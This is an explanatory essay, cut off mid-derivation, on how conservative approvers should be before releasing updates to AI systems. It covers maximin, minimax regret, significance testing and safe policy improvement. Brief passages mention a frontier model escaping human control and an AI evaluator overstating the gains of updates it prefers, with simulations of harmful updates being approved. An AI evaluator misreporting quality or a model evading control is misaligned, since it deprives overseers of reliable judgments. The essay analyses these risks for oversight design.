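# How Conservative Oversight Should Be Before Approving a Change in an AI System's Behavior

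## The approval decision and how to score it

An update to an AI system is a proposed change in how the system behaves. Developers might retrain the model's weights, rewrite its prompt, give it new tools or alter the rules it works under. Before an update reaches users, somebody decides whether to release it to all of them, release it to some or reject it. The evidence is limited, so they might release an update that harms users or reject one that would have helped them.

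The approver makes the decision and may be a team inside a company, a hospital or a regulator. The proposer submits the update and may gain from its approval. If the approver rejects the update, the version now in use, called the status quo, stays in place.

According to *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026), most organizations make this decision without much statistical discipline. Some run fixed test suites, which cannot reflect current traffic and lose their value with repeated use. Some compare business metrics between two groups of users, which is slow and does not establish that the model's answers are correct. Others have people label a random sample of traffic, which is sound but expensive. Statisticians and economists have studied the same problem for longer under the name "treatment choice", which means deciding when to replace a known treatment with a new one after a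 finite trial. Most of the vocabulary for judging an approver comes from their work.

### States, rules, errors and regret

A state is one possible truth about how good or bad the update is. The approver does not know which state is true but can list those that seem possible. Any state left off the list is ruled out before testing begins. Welfare is the value of a choice to the people it affects, and it depends on both the choice and the state. Manski (2021) points out in *Econometrics for Decision Making* that the welfare measure and the list of states are both subjective, because the measure reflects what the decision maker wants to achieve and the list reflects what he or she believes could be true.

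A decision rule specifies, before the data arrive, whether to approve an update for each possible test result. If the test consists of *N* requests and the update handles *n* of them well, the rule assigns approval or rejection to every value of *n* from 0 to *N*. Manski's lecture slides on this set-up, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, use a 1956 theorem by Karlin and Rubin to show that the only rules worth considering have a threshold, with rejection below it and approval above it. For any other rule, there is an alternative that does at least as well in every state and better in some. Much of the argument about conservatism is therefore about where to put the threshold. The empirical success rule puts it at the status quo's success rate, so the approver accepts any update that did even slightly better in the data. A significance test puts it higher, and a rule of never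 approving puts it too high for any result to pass.

Approving an update that is worse than the status quo is a Type I error, and rejecting one that is better is a Type II error. The terms come from the theory of hypothesis testing that Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson developed around 1930, in which the tester controls how often each error occurs. How bad an error is also matters to users, but a slightly worse update and a disastrous one both count as a single Type I error.

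Regret brings in the other half. It is the welfare lost in a given state by not making the best choice for that state, and the word implies nothing about anyone's feelings. When the choice depends on test data, the expected regret of a rule in state *s* is

expected regret = (probability of choosing wrongly in *s*) × (welfare lost by the wrong choice in *s*).

Armstrong, Kitagawa and Tetenov (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory and Empirical Practice*, derive ordinary hypothesis tests as the special case of this scheme in which every error of a given type carries the same loss, whatever the size of the difference. Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, objects to that feature when such tests guide medical care, because a given chance of error should be less acceptable when the patient has more to lose. To make maximum regret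 concrete, Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, suggests imagining a decision maker who must compensate everyone who got the wrong treatment, so that maximum regret is the most the decision maker could have to pay.

### An example with two extreme states

Suppose an assistant now handles 60% of requests well, a figure the approver knows from long use. The update is new, and the approver knows only that its rate is between 40% and 90%. Welfare is the share of requests handled well. The choices give the following welfare at the two ends of the range.

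| Choice | Update's true rate is 40% | Update's true rate is 90% | Worst welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Approve the update | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |

Subtracting each entry from the best entry in its column gives the regret.

| Choice | Update's true rate is 40% | Update's true rate is 90% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the status quo | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
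| Approve the update | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |

Two extreme states are enough because the loss from a wrong choice grows with the distance between the update's rate and 60%, so the worst case is always at one end of the range.

The maximin rule is the one with the highest minimum welfare across all states. Keeping the old version guarantees welfare of 0.60 and approving the update guarantees only 0.40, so a maximin approver keeps the old version. The minimax-regret rule is the one with the smallest maximum expected regret across all states. Keeping the old version could forgo 30 good answers per hundred requests, while approving the update could lose 20, so a minimax-regret approver releases the update. Releasing it to only some users can reduce the maximum regret further. The two approvers agree on the facts but differ on whether a missed improvement counts as a loss.

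Neither calculation uses probabilities for the states, so both depend heavily on the ends of the range. If the update's rate could be as low as 25%, the largest regret from approving would be 0.35, and the minimax-regret choice would also be to keep the old version.

Suppose the approver tests the update on ten randomly drawn requests and follows the empirical success rule, approving the update if it handles more than six of them well. The binomial distribution gives the chance of a wrong decision in each state.

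| Update's true rate | Better choice | Chance of the wrong verdict | Welfare lost if wrong | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | Keep | 5.5% | 0.20 | 0.011 |
| 50% | Keep | 17.2% | 0.10 | 0.017 |
| 70% | Approve | 35.0% | 0.10 | 0.035 |
| 90% | Approve | 1.3% | 0.30 | 0.004 |

The largest expected regret is about 0.036, when the true rate is near 72%. Without a test, the lowest such maximum for an all-or-nothing choice was 0.20. Errors are frequent only where they do little harm. At a true rate of 61%, the approver would wrongly reject the update more than half the time, but the expected loss is below 0.01. Large losses require a large gap between the versions, which even ten requests are usually enough to detect. A maximin approver gains nothing from the test, because the maximin rule keeps the status quo regardless of the results.

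### Why a rule answers for samples that never occurred

The chances in the last table refer to test results that might have come up, though an approver sees only one. It makes sense to judge the decision by all of them because a single result is compatible with both a good update and a bad one. An update with a true rate of 50% scores seven out of ten about 12% of the time, and one with a true rate of 90% does so about 6% of the time. An approver who sees a seven cannot tell from it alone whether approval is right. Before the test, though, the approver can work out how often a given plan would go wrong for each possible true rate, and how serious the errors would be.

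Opocher stresses that the guarantee behind this way of scoring covers the method of producing recommendations, not the recommendation from any one sample. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (Lim and Park, 2026) treats this limit as an objection, and describes a drug regulator that publishes its approval rule, receives trial data that meet every condition, and rejects the drug anyway. A rule that looked best beforehand may look wrong once the data are in, which gives the approver a motive to abandon it.

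Lim and Park also point out that, under general conditions, an approver who sticks to a maximin or minimax-regret rule is committed to acting, after seeing the data, as if they had started with one particular set of probabilities over the states and maximized expected value. These "least favorable" probabilities are the ones an opponent would pick to make the approver's problem as hard as possible. An approver who finds them absurd given the actual test result has some reason to depart from the rule. But an approver who follows the published rule only when they like its verdict is following a different, unstated rule, and the error rates calculated for the published one no longer apply.

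### Origins in Wald, Savage and Manski

The statistician Abraham Wald introduced most of this framework in a 1939 paper and completed it in the 1950 book *Statistical Decision Functions*. He treated statistics as choosing actions, with a loss for each combination of action and state. *From Wald to Savage* (Giocoli, 2011) recounts a practical problem behind some of this work. Early in 1943, a US Navy captain complained that trials of naval shells ran on for thousands of rounds after a seasoned expert would have known the result. Wald responded with a test that stops as soon as there is enough evidence.

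For cases where nobody can assign probabilities to the states, Wald proposed guarding against the worst one. His argument treated the problem as a two-person game in which Nature chooses the state and the statistician chooses the rule. Although Nature has no wish to harm anyone, Wald thought it "perhaps not unreasonable" to act as if it did. He offered little defense of the principle beyond calling it a reasonable solution.

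The statistician Leonard Savage reviewed Wald's book in 1951 and criticized it for not distinguishing the loss caused by a wrong choice from low income itself. The two coincide only if the best attainable income is zero in every state. They differ in the assistant example because the best attainable welfare is 0.60 in one extreme state and 0.90 in the other. Savage called the worst-income version "ultra-pessimistic" and noted that it could make any amount of experimentation irrelevant to the decision. He instead measured how far a choice falls short of the best one available in each state, which is now called regret.

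In the lecture slides, Manski says the theory's rapid development ended in the 1960s, except among Bayesian statisticians, and suggests this was because the mathematics was hard and statisticians had lost interest in decisions. *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations* (Manski 2004) revived the theory by applying minimax regret to the problem of a planner who must assign treatments after a randomized trial. It derived an upper limit on the largest regret of rules that pick whichever treatment did best in the trial, and worked out how large a trial must be before the planner can safely tailor treatment to more of people's observed characteristics. Opocher credits the paper with starting the current literature on choosing policies from experimental data.

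### From treatments to AI updates

The same basic structure applies to an AI update, which has a status quo to beat, a sample of test results, and a population that will be affected by the outcome. Balachandran sets up the problem in these terms, as a choice between promoting a candidate model to replace the incumbent and blocking it.

With software, unlike in medicine, an approver can run both versions on the same request. Where the versions give the same answer they earn the same score, so their success rates cannot differ by more than the share of requests on which they disagree. Balachandran puts agreement at 80% to 99.9% of traffic for realistic updates. If an update changes 5% of the answers, neither a wrongful approval nor a wrongful rejection can lower the success rate by more than 0.05, and the approver can know this without grading any answers. A range as wide as 40% to 90% is possible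 only if the update changes at least three answers in ten. The bound holds for tasks such as classification, where the score depends only on the answer given. Balachandran does not claim it for open-ended conversation that a judge must rate.

Other assumptions are less secure. Manski's model assumes that each person's outcome depends only on their own treatment, but code that an assistant writes for one user may run on many other people's computers. The standard theory also assumes that the trial population matches the population treated later, but test requests may not resemble real ones. OpenAI tested an update to its GPT-4o model before releasing it in April 2025, but withdrew it within days.

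A drug trial typically ends in one decision, while AI developers submit one update after another. If each update is allowed to be slightly worse than the last, the small losses can add up to a large decline, which biostatisticians call bio-creep. *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device* (2019) examines this problem for medical AI. *Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) proposes that a validator freeze each new version of an AI data analyst and test it on fresh simulated data, while capping the chance of ever deploying a version whose error rate is too high. The basic theory takes the data as given, but a developer who gains from approval may also choose the tests and decide which versions to submit.

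Rare harms are another problem for the theory, because a test of ordinary size gives almost no evidence about them. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a test with no harmful outputs should change the odds between two harm rates, one double the other. If the higher rate is 1 in 100, 458 clean prompts cut the odds in its favor by a factor of ten. If it is 1 in 1,000, 520 clean prompts only reduce those odds to 77% of what they were. An average success rate also hides rare harms, since an update could raise it from 60% to 70% and still introduce a catastrophic failure in one request out of a million.

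### Five positions

Approvers who favor worst-case caution compare choices by the lowest welfare each could bring, so they keep the status quo if the update might turn out worse. Those who require statistical proof approve the update only if a test result that good would rarely occur by chance. Those who use minimax regret count a missed improvement as a loss, as they do a harmful release, and look for the rule that keeps the larger of the two losses as small as possible. Those who use expected value assign probabilities to the states and approve if the benefits outweigh the harms on average. Staged approval replaces the single verdict with a release to a limited share of users, which the approver expands or withdraws as evidence arrives.

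## Judging an update by its worst possible outcome

Worst-case caution means following the maximin rule, which is hard to defend as a rule for every decision. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares an option that yields 7 in one state and 6 in another with an option that yields 15 and 5. Someone following maximin takes the first option, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1. If the second state had a probability of only 1%, this choice would arguably be absurd. Defenders of maximin have therefore tried to specify when it applies.

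### Gardiner's conditions

The best-known attempt is "A Core Precautionary Principle" (2006) by the philosopher Stephen Gardiner. Precautionary principles hold, roughly, that people should guard against a serious harm before science has established that it will occur. Critics call them vague and extreme. Gardiner answered by limiting precaution to cases that meet conditions adapted from John Rawls, the political philosopher, who had asked when maximin is a reasonable way to choose. In the encyclopedia's summary there are four:

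1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or any estimate is extremely insecure.
2. The decision makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes under consideration are realistic.

Together these criteria make a strong case for judging options by their worst outcomes. Without trustworthy probabilities, an approver cannot calculate which choice is better on average. If the guaranteed minimum is tolerable and anything above it matters little, the approver loses little by being cautious. If the alternative could lead to an unacceptable outcome, taking the guarantee is sensible. Gardiner gives buying insurance as an everyday example. *Ethics and Global Climate Change* (Gardiner, 2004) had already applied Rawls's criteria to climate policy. Some predicted effects of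 warming are catastrophic, and the probabilities of abrupt change are unknown. Stabilizing emissions would cost about 2% of world production by the estimates of the time, which Gardiner thought small compared with the possible losses.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* distinguishes two reasons for attending to the worst case: people who lack precise probabilities should decide as if the probabilities were unfavorable, and worse outcomes deserve more attention even when their probabilities are clear. Gardiner's conditions depend on a lack of probabilities, so the case for maximin weakens as evidence accumulates. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) disputes that the conditions capture what people mean by precaution, and offers a few safety practices from navigation as a better match.

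### A routine update and a frontier release

Suppose a developer rewrites the prompt of the assistant that handles 60% of requests well. The developer can estimate rough probabilities from the results of earlier prompt changes and by running both versions on the same requests. Gains above the guaranteed minimum matter a great deal, because the assistant still handles 40% of requests badly. The worst realistic result is poorer answers until the developer restores the old prompt, which users would dislike but few would call unacceptable. This routine update therefore does not meet Gardiner's conditions. An update might meet them if the assistant controls something irreversible, such as payments or drug doses.

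Judging by the worst possible outcome is easier to justify for the release of a frontier model, one more capable than any before it. Past releases are a weak guide to a system with new abilities, and tests of ordinary size reveal little about rare harms. The feared outcomes include a model that helps someone make a biological weapon or that escapes human control, and almost nobody would accept those in exchange for better software. If the developer publishes the model's weights, nobody can recall them.

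People disagree about whether such outcomes are realistic. They also disagree about the gains, since anyone who expects new medicines from the model will not consider its benefits minor. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the economist Jonathan Aldred instead reads Gardiner's condition on gains to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain can outweigh them. The medicines would then not count against caution, but the approver would have to reject any release with a realistic chance of catastrophe, however small. *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* proves impossibility results for two versions of the principle, illustrating how hard it is to combine precaution with any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods.

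Maximin also needs a safe alternative. If a competitor will release a similar model next month, rejecting the update does not guarantee a tolerable outcome, because the same catastrophe could happen anyway. The conditions for maximin are therefore met only in a narrow class of decisions, where the release is irreversible, the dangers are credible and refusal would prevent the new abilities from becoming available. Gardiner observed in 2004 that many critics of precaution in practical disputes are really arguing that these conditions do not hold.

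### Why no test result can win approval

If an approver starts with maximin, good test results usually cannot change the verdict. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2026) gives an exact condition under which never approving is maximin optimal whatever the data.

Let W₀(s) be the welfare from the status quo in state *s*, and W₁(s) the welfare from the update. Suppose there is at least one state in which the update is no better than the status quo. Then never approving is maximin optimal if

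lowest W₀(s) across all states = lowest W₀(s) across states where W₁(s) ≤ W₀(s).

The condition requires that the old version's worst result be possible in a state where the update would not have helped. If the approver knows how well the old version performs, W₀(s) is the same in every state, so the condition holds.

The proof is short, and the assistant example shows each step.

1. Take any decision rule, and let *p* be its chance of approving the update in a given state. Expected welfare in that state is W₀ + *p* × (W₁ − W₀).
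2. If the update's true rate is 40%, this equals 0.60 − 0.20 × *p*. Since *p* cannot be negative, no rule can achieve more than 0.60 in that state.
3. No rule's lowest expected welfare across all states can therefore exceed 0.60.
4. Never approving gives 0.60 in every state, so no rule has a higher minimum.

The general proof replaces 0.60 with the old version's lowest welfare among the states where the update is no better. The proof does not depend on the size or quality of the test. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) adds that ignoring the data is the only maximin solution when every other rule has some chance of choosing the option with the lower minimum in a state where that option does badly.

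The next table compares four rules for a test of ten requests, when the update's true rate could be anywhere from 40% to 90%.

| Rule | Lowest expected welfare | Expected welfare if the true rate is 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Never approve | 0.6000 | 0.600 |
| Approve only after ten successes | 0.5999 | 0.705 |
| Approve after seven or more | 0.583 | 0.896 |
| Always approve | 0.400 | 0.900 |

If approval requires ten successes out of ten, users lose at worst about one good answer in 8,000 requests, and they could gain ten per hundred. A maximin approver still prefers never to approve, because the rule's lowest expected welfare is 0.5999 and never approving guarantees 0.6000. A larger test reduces the possible loss but does not remove it. With 1,000 requests, the lowest expected welfare of the empirical success rule rises to about 0.597. Releasing the update to 1% of users does not satisfy a maximin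 approver either, because those users would be worse off if the true success rate were 40%.

Savage mentioned the problem in passing in 1951, and Manski proved in 2004 that it arises when the planner knows the status quo's average outcome. Montiel Olea and colleagues extended the proof to cases where that average is unknown. Their model assumes normally distributed data, but the argument above does not need that assumption. *Minimax and the value of information* (Sadler 2015) discusses a later example of Savage's in which a maximin chooser ignores even "extensive" information, and a 1992 argument by Giovanni Parmigiani that minimax regret has the same flaw. Montiel Olea and colleagues think the flaw matters more for maximin in realistic problems, because many studies have found minimax-regret rules that use the data.

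Even without sampling error, a vote may not show whether an update raises average welfare. Manski (2024), in *Using Ordinal Voting to Compare the Utilitarian Welfare of a Status Quo*, considers a whole population that votes between an existing policy and a new one. Each person's welfare lies between 0 and 1, and everyone votes for the policy that gives them more. Suppose each user of the assistant gets 0.60 from the old version and 95% vote for the update. Those voters might gain almost nothing, and the other 5% might drop to zero, so the update's average welfare could be as low as 0.57, or as high as 0.98. The maximin planner keeps the old version because 0.57 is below 0.60, and would do so even if 99% voted for the update, when the lower limit is 0.594.

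Manski warns in *Status Quo Deference and Policy Choice under Ambiguity* that deferring to the status quo can also prevent a society from learning the merits of innovations. The evidence needed to judge an AI update may come only from real users, and a maximin approver never releases updates to them.

### When the old version is uncertain or getting worse

Maximin favors the old version only if its worst result is better than the update's. Suppose a change in users' software might cut the old version's success rate to 35%, while the update's rate is still between 40% and 90%. If both low points could occur together, the same proof works with the two versions swapped. The maximin approver still ignores the test result, but now releases the update, even if the update fails all ten requests.

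Test results matter to a maximin approver when each version does badly in a state where the other does well. For example, a developer might tune a filter that blocks attacks on an AI system to catch a new technique, which attackers may or may not have adopted. The entries below are the share of traffic that the original and updated filters each handle correctly.

| Choice | New technique is common | New technique is rare |
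|---|---|---|
| Keep the old filter | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Approve the updated filter | 0.70 | 0.20 |

The theorem's condition fails here because the old filter's lowest welfare across all states is 0.30, but its welfare is 0.60 in the only state where the update is no better. Suppose a test identifies the true state nine times out of ten, and the approver releases the update when the test indicates that the technique is common. Expected welfare is then 0.66 if the technique is common and 0.56 if it is rare. This guarantees expected welfare of at least 0.56, compared with 0.30 from always keeping the old filter.

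Even without a test, sending 37.5% of the traffic to the updated filter would guarantee 0.45 in both states. *Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (2022) notes that a maximin planner may have reason to split a population this way when the two options' worst outcomes cannot occur together. If they can occur together, splitting generally lowers the minimum.

Maximin gives no guidance if both versions could be equally disastrous. Montiel Olea and colleagues point out that when both options have unknown welfare and can be arbitrarily bad, every decision rule is typically maximin optimal. An approver who fears the same catastrophe with or without a frontier release is in a similar position.

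### Excluding implausible states

A defender of maximin can reply that the approver should drop unrealistic states, as Gardiner's fourth condition suggests. Maximin would then recommend approval if the update could not plausibly be worse than the old version. But as Manski notes, a finite sample alone does not rule out any state. Even after a million successful requests, a true success rate of 40% is logically possible, so the approver still has to decide when a state is too implausible to keep.

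One way is to keep only the states inside a confidence interval, a range calculated so that it contains the true value in a chosen share of samples. If the update handles 700 of 1,000 requests well, the 95% interval runs from about 67% to 73%. The lower end is above 60%, so the approver releases it. With ten requests the method is much stricter. Nine successes give an interval starting near 55%, and only a perfect score puts the lower end above 60%.

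This lets maximin respond to evidence but removes the guarantee that justified it. The interval will miss the true rate in up to 5% of samples, and the approver may then release a worse update. The verdict also depends on whether the approver chooses a 95% or a 99.9% interval. Maximin doesn't determine that choice, so the approver must still decide how much risk of error to accept.

Rare catastrophes are harder to exclude because no practical test can rule out a disastrous failure that occurs once in a million requests, so the approver must judge whether the threat is credible. According to *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* (2021), plausible versions of the precautionary principle need a threshold for what counts as a real possibility, and critics doubt that anyone can formulate one. If the threshold is a probability, the approver needs information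 about probabilities, but the reason for using maximin was that this information was missing.

The philosopher David Resnik proposed judging threats by scientific plausibility, using criteria such as precedent, analogy and explanatory power. By these criteria, a threat can be plausible even if people think it almost certainly won't happen. Approvers then don't need to estimate a probability, but two of them could apply the criteria to the same frontier model and reach opposite conclusions. Plausibility is hardest to judge for new kinds of failure, the ones that worry people most, because they have no close precedent.

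### Guaranteeing an improvement over the old version

The approver can also change what the worst case measures. Instead of asking how bad the update could be, the approver asks how much worse it could be than the old version in the same state. Petrik, Chow and Ghavamzadeh (2016), in *Safe Policy Improvement by Minimizing Robust Baseline Regret*, develop this idea for systems that make a sequence of decisions. A policy specifies what the system does in each situation, and the baseline is the policy now in use. The developer has a model of how situations follow from actions, with limits on how wrong the model could be. Those limits define a set of possible worlds. The method looks for the policy with the largest value of

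lowest, across possible worlds, of (return from the new policy − return from the baseline),

where the return is the total reward over time, with later rewards counting less. Keeping the baseline scores zero, so the method never recommends a policy that does worse in any of the possible worlds.

The common alternative requires the new policy's lowest return to be at least as high as the baseline's highest return. This can compare the new policy in a bad world with the baseline in a good one. In an example from the paper, the baseline returns −10 in the bad world and 10 in the good one, while the new policy returns −9 and 11. The new policy is better by 1 in both worlds, but the test rejects it because −9 is less than 10, and would even reject the baseline when compared with itself. The same problem could arise with two versions of an AI assistant if harder requests would lower both success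 rates together.

The method also allows partial approval, in which the system uses the new policy where the evidence is good and the baseline everywhere else. A developer might release an update for coding requests, where it has clearly helped, and leave the old version to answer medical questions. The exact problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every large case in reasonable time, so Petrik and colleagues tested an approximate version on simulated customer interactions with a website. When data were scarce, it improved on the baseline more than the other methods did. Optimizing the estimated model as if it were exact sometimes produced a policy much worse than the baseline.

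For a single decision about one update, the method helps less than the example suggests. Petrik and colleagues prove that if the developer knows exactly how the baseline behaves, the problem becomes ordinary worst-case optimization. In the assistant example, the update's worst possible improvement is −0.20 and keeping the old version scores zero, so the approver keeps the old version. Test results do not change that decision as long as the 40% state stays on the list. The method can respond to data because its set of possible worlds shrinks as the sample grows. It therefore depends on excluding states and loses the same certainty, since the set contains the truth only with high probability.

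Measuring improvement has another drawback when the old version is failing. The updated filter is worse than the old one by 0.40 if the new attack technique is rare. As long as that state is possible, an approver who demands a guaranteed improvement must keep the old filter, even though maximin would have based the decision on the test. The measure also doesn't account for absolute welfare. A policy that returns −9 instead of −10 counts as a safe improvement even if both results are intolerable, although the original reason for worst-case caution was to secure tolerable outcomes.

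### Scoring a rule by its likely results

The no-data result assumes that the approver averages a rule's welfare over all the samples that might occur, so even a tiny chance of wrongful approval lowers the score. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* considers scoring each rule by a quantile of its welfare instead. With the 10th percentile, for example, the score is the welfare that the rule reaches or exceeds in at least 90% of samples. A rule that uses the data can then be maximin optimal, provided its error probabilities are not too large.

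In the assistant example, a rule keeps its 10th-percentile welfare at 0.60 if it approves inferior updates less than 10% of the time. An update just below the old version's 60% would handle at least eight of ten requests well in about 17% of tests, and at least nine in about 5%. The approver can therefore release an update that handles nine well without lowering the 10th percentile below 0.60. But the 10th percentile doesn't reflect how bad the wrongly approved updates are. If they are approved less than 10% of the time, it stays at 0.60 whether they lose one good answer in a hundred or cause a disaster.

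## Requiring strong statistical proof of improvement

When statistical proof is required, the approver chooses in advance how often they are willing to approve an update that is no improvement, and sets the threshold to match. The 10th-percentile score implies a similar cap on wrongful approvals, but requiring statistical proof makes the cap the basis of the decision.

### Significance, power and margins

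A test starts from a null hypothesis, which here is that the update is no better than the old version. The significance level is the highest acceptable chance of approving an update when the null hypothesis is true, usually 5% by convention. The assistant's old version has a 60% success rate, so an approver who requires at least nine successes in the ten-request test stays within the 5% limit.

Power is the chance of approving an update that is better by a stated amount. The ten-request test has little of it: 15% if the update's true rate is 70%, and 74% if the rate is 90%. A larger sample raises the power. Armstrong and colleagues give the usual planning formula for large samples:

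smallest detectable gain = (z₁ + z₂) × standard error.

The standard error measures how much the estimated gain varies from sample to sample. The two z values from the normal distribution are 1.645 for a 5% significance level and 0.842 for 80% power. The approver needs about 150 requests by this formula to detect a rise from 60% to 70%, and about 600 to detect a rise to 65%.

Some updates are worth having because they are cheaper or faster, even if they don't improve the main measure. A non-inferiority test checks only that such an update is not worse than the old version by more than a set margin. The approver calculates a lower confidence bound, a figure that lies below the true value in 95% of samples, and compares it with the old version's performance minus the margin. Suppose the old version handles 60% of requests well, and the update handles 610 of 1,000 well. The lower bound on the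 update's success rate is about 58.5%, so the test does not show an improvement over 60%. With a margin of two points, the lower bound only has to exceed 58%, and the approver can release the update. The approver has to fix the margin before seeing the data, since almost any update passes if the margin is wide enough.

### The case for a cap on wrongful approvals

The cap holds whatever the update's true success rate is, so the approver does not need to estimate how likely good updates are. Armstrong and colleagues quote Neyman and Pearson, who wanted rules ensuring that "in the long run of experience, we shall not be too often wrong". In the normal model that Armstrong and colleagues use, no rule with the same cap approves good updates more often than the standard test.

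People who disagree about an update may still agree on a test for it. Armstrong and colleagues draw here on an argument Savage made in 1954. Each member of a group judges a decision rule, such as a test, by the loss they expect from it, given their own beliefs. If the expected loss is small in every possible state of the world, no member will think that adopting the rule is a serious mistake. The agreement has to be binding, because someone who was sure the update was harmful will want to withdraw once it passes the test. Researchers commit themselves by registering an analysis plan before an experiment, and an AI developer could do the same by publishing its threshold and test procedure.

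A published procedure is also easy to audit. An outsider can check that the developer released the version it tested, used fresh data and did the arithmetic correctly, without having to judge whether the approver's beliefs about the update were reasonable.

### Keeping the old policy where data are thin

Researchers have built this kind of test into reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) describes an algorithm whose user sets a minimum performance, such as the old policy's, and an acceptable chance of returning a policy that falls below it. The algorithm uses a fifth of the logged data to choose one candidate policy and the rest to test it. The test data are kept separate because trying two candidates on the same data could double the error rate. If the lower confidence bound on the candidate's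 performance reaches the minimum, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it reports that it found no solution, and the old policy stays.

The logs come from the old policy, so the algorithm has to estimate how the new one would have done. It weights each logged episode by how likely the new policy would have been to take the same actions, relative to the old one. A few episodes can get very large weights, which makes the estimate unreliable. Thomas and colleagues compared three ways of calculating the lower bound. The strictest needed 900 episodes to improve a policy for Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a car with a weak engine must climb a hill. A bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, supported improvements after as few as 50 episodes, though its error rate can exceed the chosen level.

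The strict bound requires more evidence than is needed to keep the error rate under the cap. In 100,000 trials on simulated data with a known mean, it made no errors, although the chosen level allowed 5%. The cap also applies to one round of improvement at a time, and over *k* rounds it can grow to *k* times the chosen level, as Thomas (2017) notes in *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015*.

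This method accepts or rejects a whole policy, whereas the algorithm in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2017) decides which individual actions the new policy can change. It counts how often each action appears in the logs for each situation. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy takes that action in that situation as often as the old one did. The algorithm optimizes only the remaining choices.

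Laroche and colleagues tested baseline bootstrapping on a grid of 25 squares that an agent must cross. Ordinary learning from the logs improved on the old policy on average but fairly often produced terrible policies, because the old policy had tried some actions only once or twice and a lucky outcome made them look good. Baseline bootstrapping avoided nearly all of these failures. But in a second set of problems, it was too cautious when the old policy was bad and data were scarce. Ordinary learning then did better both on average and in its worst runs, because the old policy had little worth preserving.

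The formal guarantee needs far more data than the experiments used. For the 25-square grid, the paper's formula requires about eight million observations of every action in every square to keep any loss below 0.1 with 95% confidence, but a threshold of 20 observations was enough in the experiments. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes the data requirement as substantial. Both that paper and *Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (2025) define a safe improvement as a change that, with high probability, loses no more than a chosen amount. This is in effect a non-inferiority test, so a "safe improvement" may be slightly worse than the old policy.

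*Policy Learning with Abstention* (Sawarni, Jin and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its method first finds a set of policies that all look nearly optimal, and uses the old policy for any case where they disagree. The combined policy must then pass a test on separate data, which requires a lower bound on its improvement to be above zero. In simulations with 1,000 or more observations, this method found improvements more often than both tested versions of Thomas's method, and returned a worse policy at most 5% of the time. With 500 or fewer observations, a simpler method that tested the policy with the highest estimated value did better.

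Other researchers have extended the guarantees to larger systems. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) keeps each update close to the current policy while a neural network learns from live interaction. On 57 Atari games, the method matched or exceeded strong standard algorithms. *Hi-CoLA* (2026) applies the idea to buses with flexible routes. It learns a lower bound on performance from operating data, searches for the policy with the highest bound, and issues a certificate for or against deployment.

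### A rule for agents that modify themselves

Some AI agents now rewrite their own prompts, memories and workflows. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (Lonkar, 2026) proposes a rule for deciding whether to keep such a change.

1. The developer freezes the update and then draws test tasks that nobody used to build or tune it.
2. The old and new versions attempt the same tasks, and an evaluator scores each attempt between 0 and 1.
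3. On at least one main objective, the lower bound on the gain must reach a minimum worthwhile improvement.
4. On every protected ability, the lower bound must rule out a loss larger than a set margin, compared with a fixed reference version.
5. The update must pass every mandatory check, such as limits on tools and data access, however well it scores.

The developer sets all objectives, margins and checks before the test. An update that passes goes to a limited release. One that fails may be bad or may only lack evidence. Lonkar recommends recording which, even though the old version stays in use in both cases.

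The evaluator is often another AI model, which might prefer the update's style even when the work is no better. Lonkar therefore requires a second sample of tasks, on which the developer compares the evaluator with a more trustworthy procedure, such as an automatic proof of correctness or careful human grading. The lower bound on the gain then becomes

lower bound = *d* − √(2 ln(1/*e*) / *n*) − [*b* + √(8 ln(1/*c*) / *m*)],

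where *d* is the average gain that the evaluator reported on *n* test tasks, and *b* is the average amount by which it overstated the gain on *m* calibration tasks. The square roots allow for sampling error, and *e* and *c* are the accepted chances of error in the two parts. The developer has to repeat the calibration for each update, because each one may appeal to the evaluator in a new way.

Lonkar's only test of the rule is a stylized simulation with no real agent. It contains 3,000 series of ten updates, with each update equally likely to raise the true score by 0.25 or lower it by 0.10. When the evaluator overstated gains by 0.25, a version of the rule without calibration approved at least one harmful update in 2,997 of the series. The calibrated rule approved no harmful updates, but it also rejected some good ones. With 5,000 test tasks and 5,000 calibration tasks for each measure,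 it accepted between 53% and 76% of the beneficial updates, while the uncalibrated rule accepted them all. With 20,000 of each, both rules accepted every beneficial update.

In another simulation, the calibration tasks showed an overstatement of 0.05 when the true figure was 0.25. This made a harmful update look like an improvement of 0.10, and the rule approved at least one harmful update in every series. These results depend on the numbers Lonkar chose, so they illustrate the mathematics but don't show how biased real evaluators are or whether developers could afford the testing.

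### The cost of proving a small gain

Lonkar's bound relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far the average of independent, bounded numbers is likely to stray from its true mean. For *n* score differences between −1 and 1,

chance that the measured gain exceeds the true gain by *h* or more ≤ exp(−*nh*²/2).

Setting the right-hand side to 5% and solving for *n* gives

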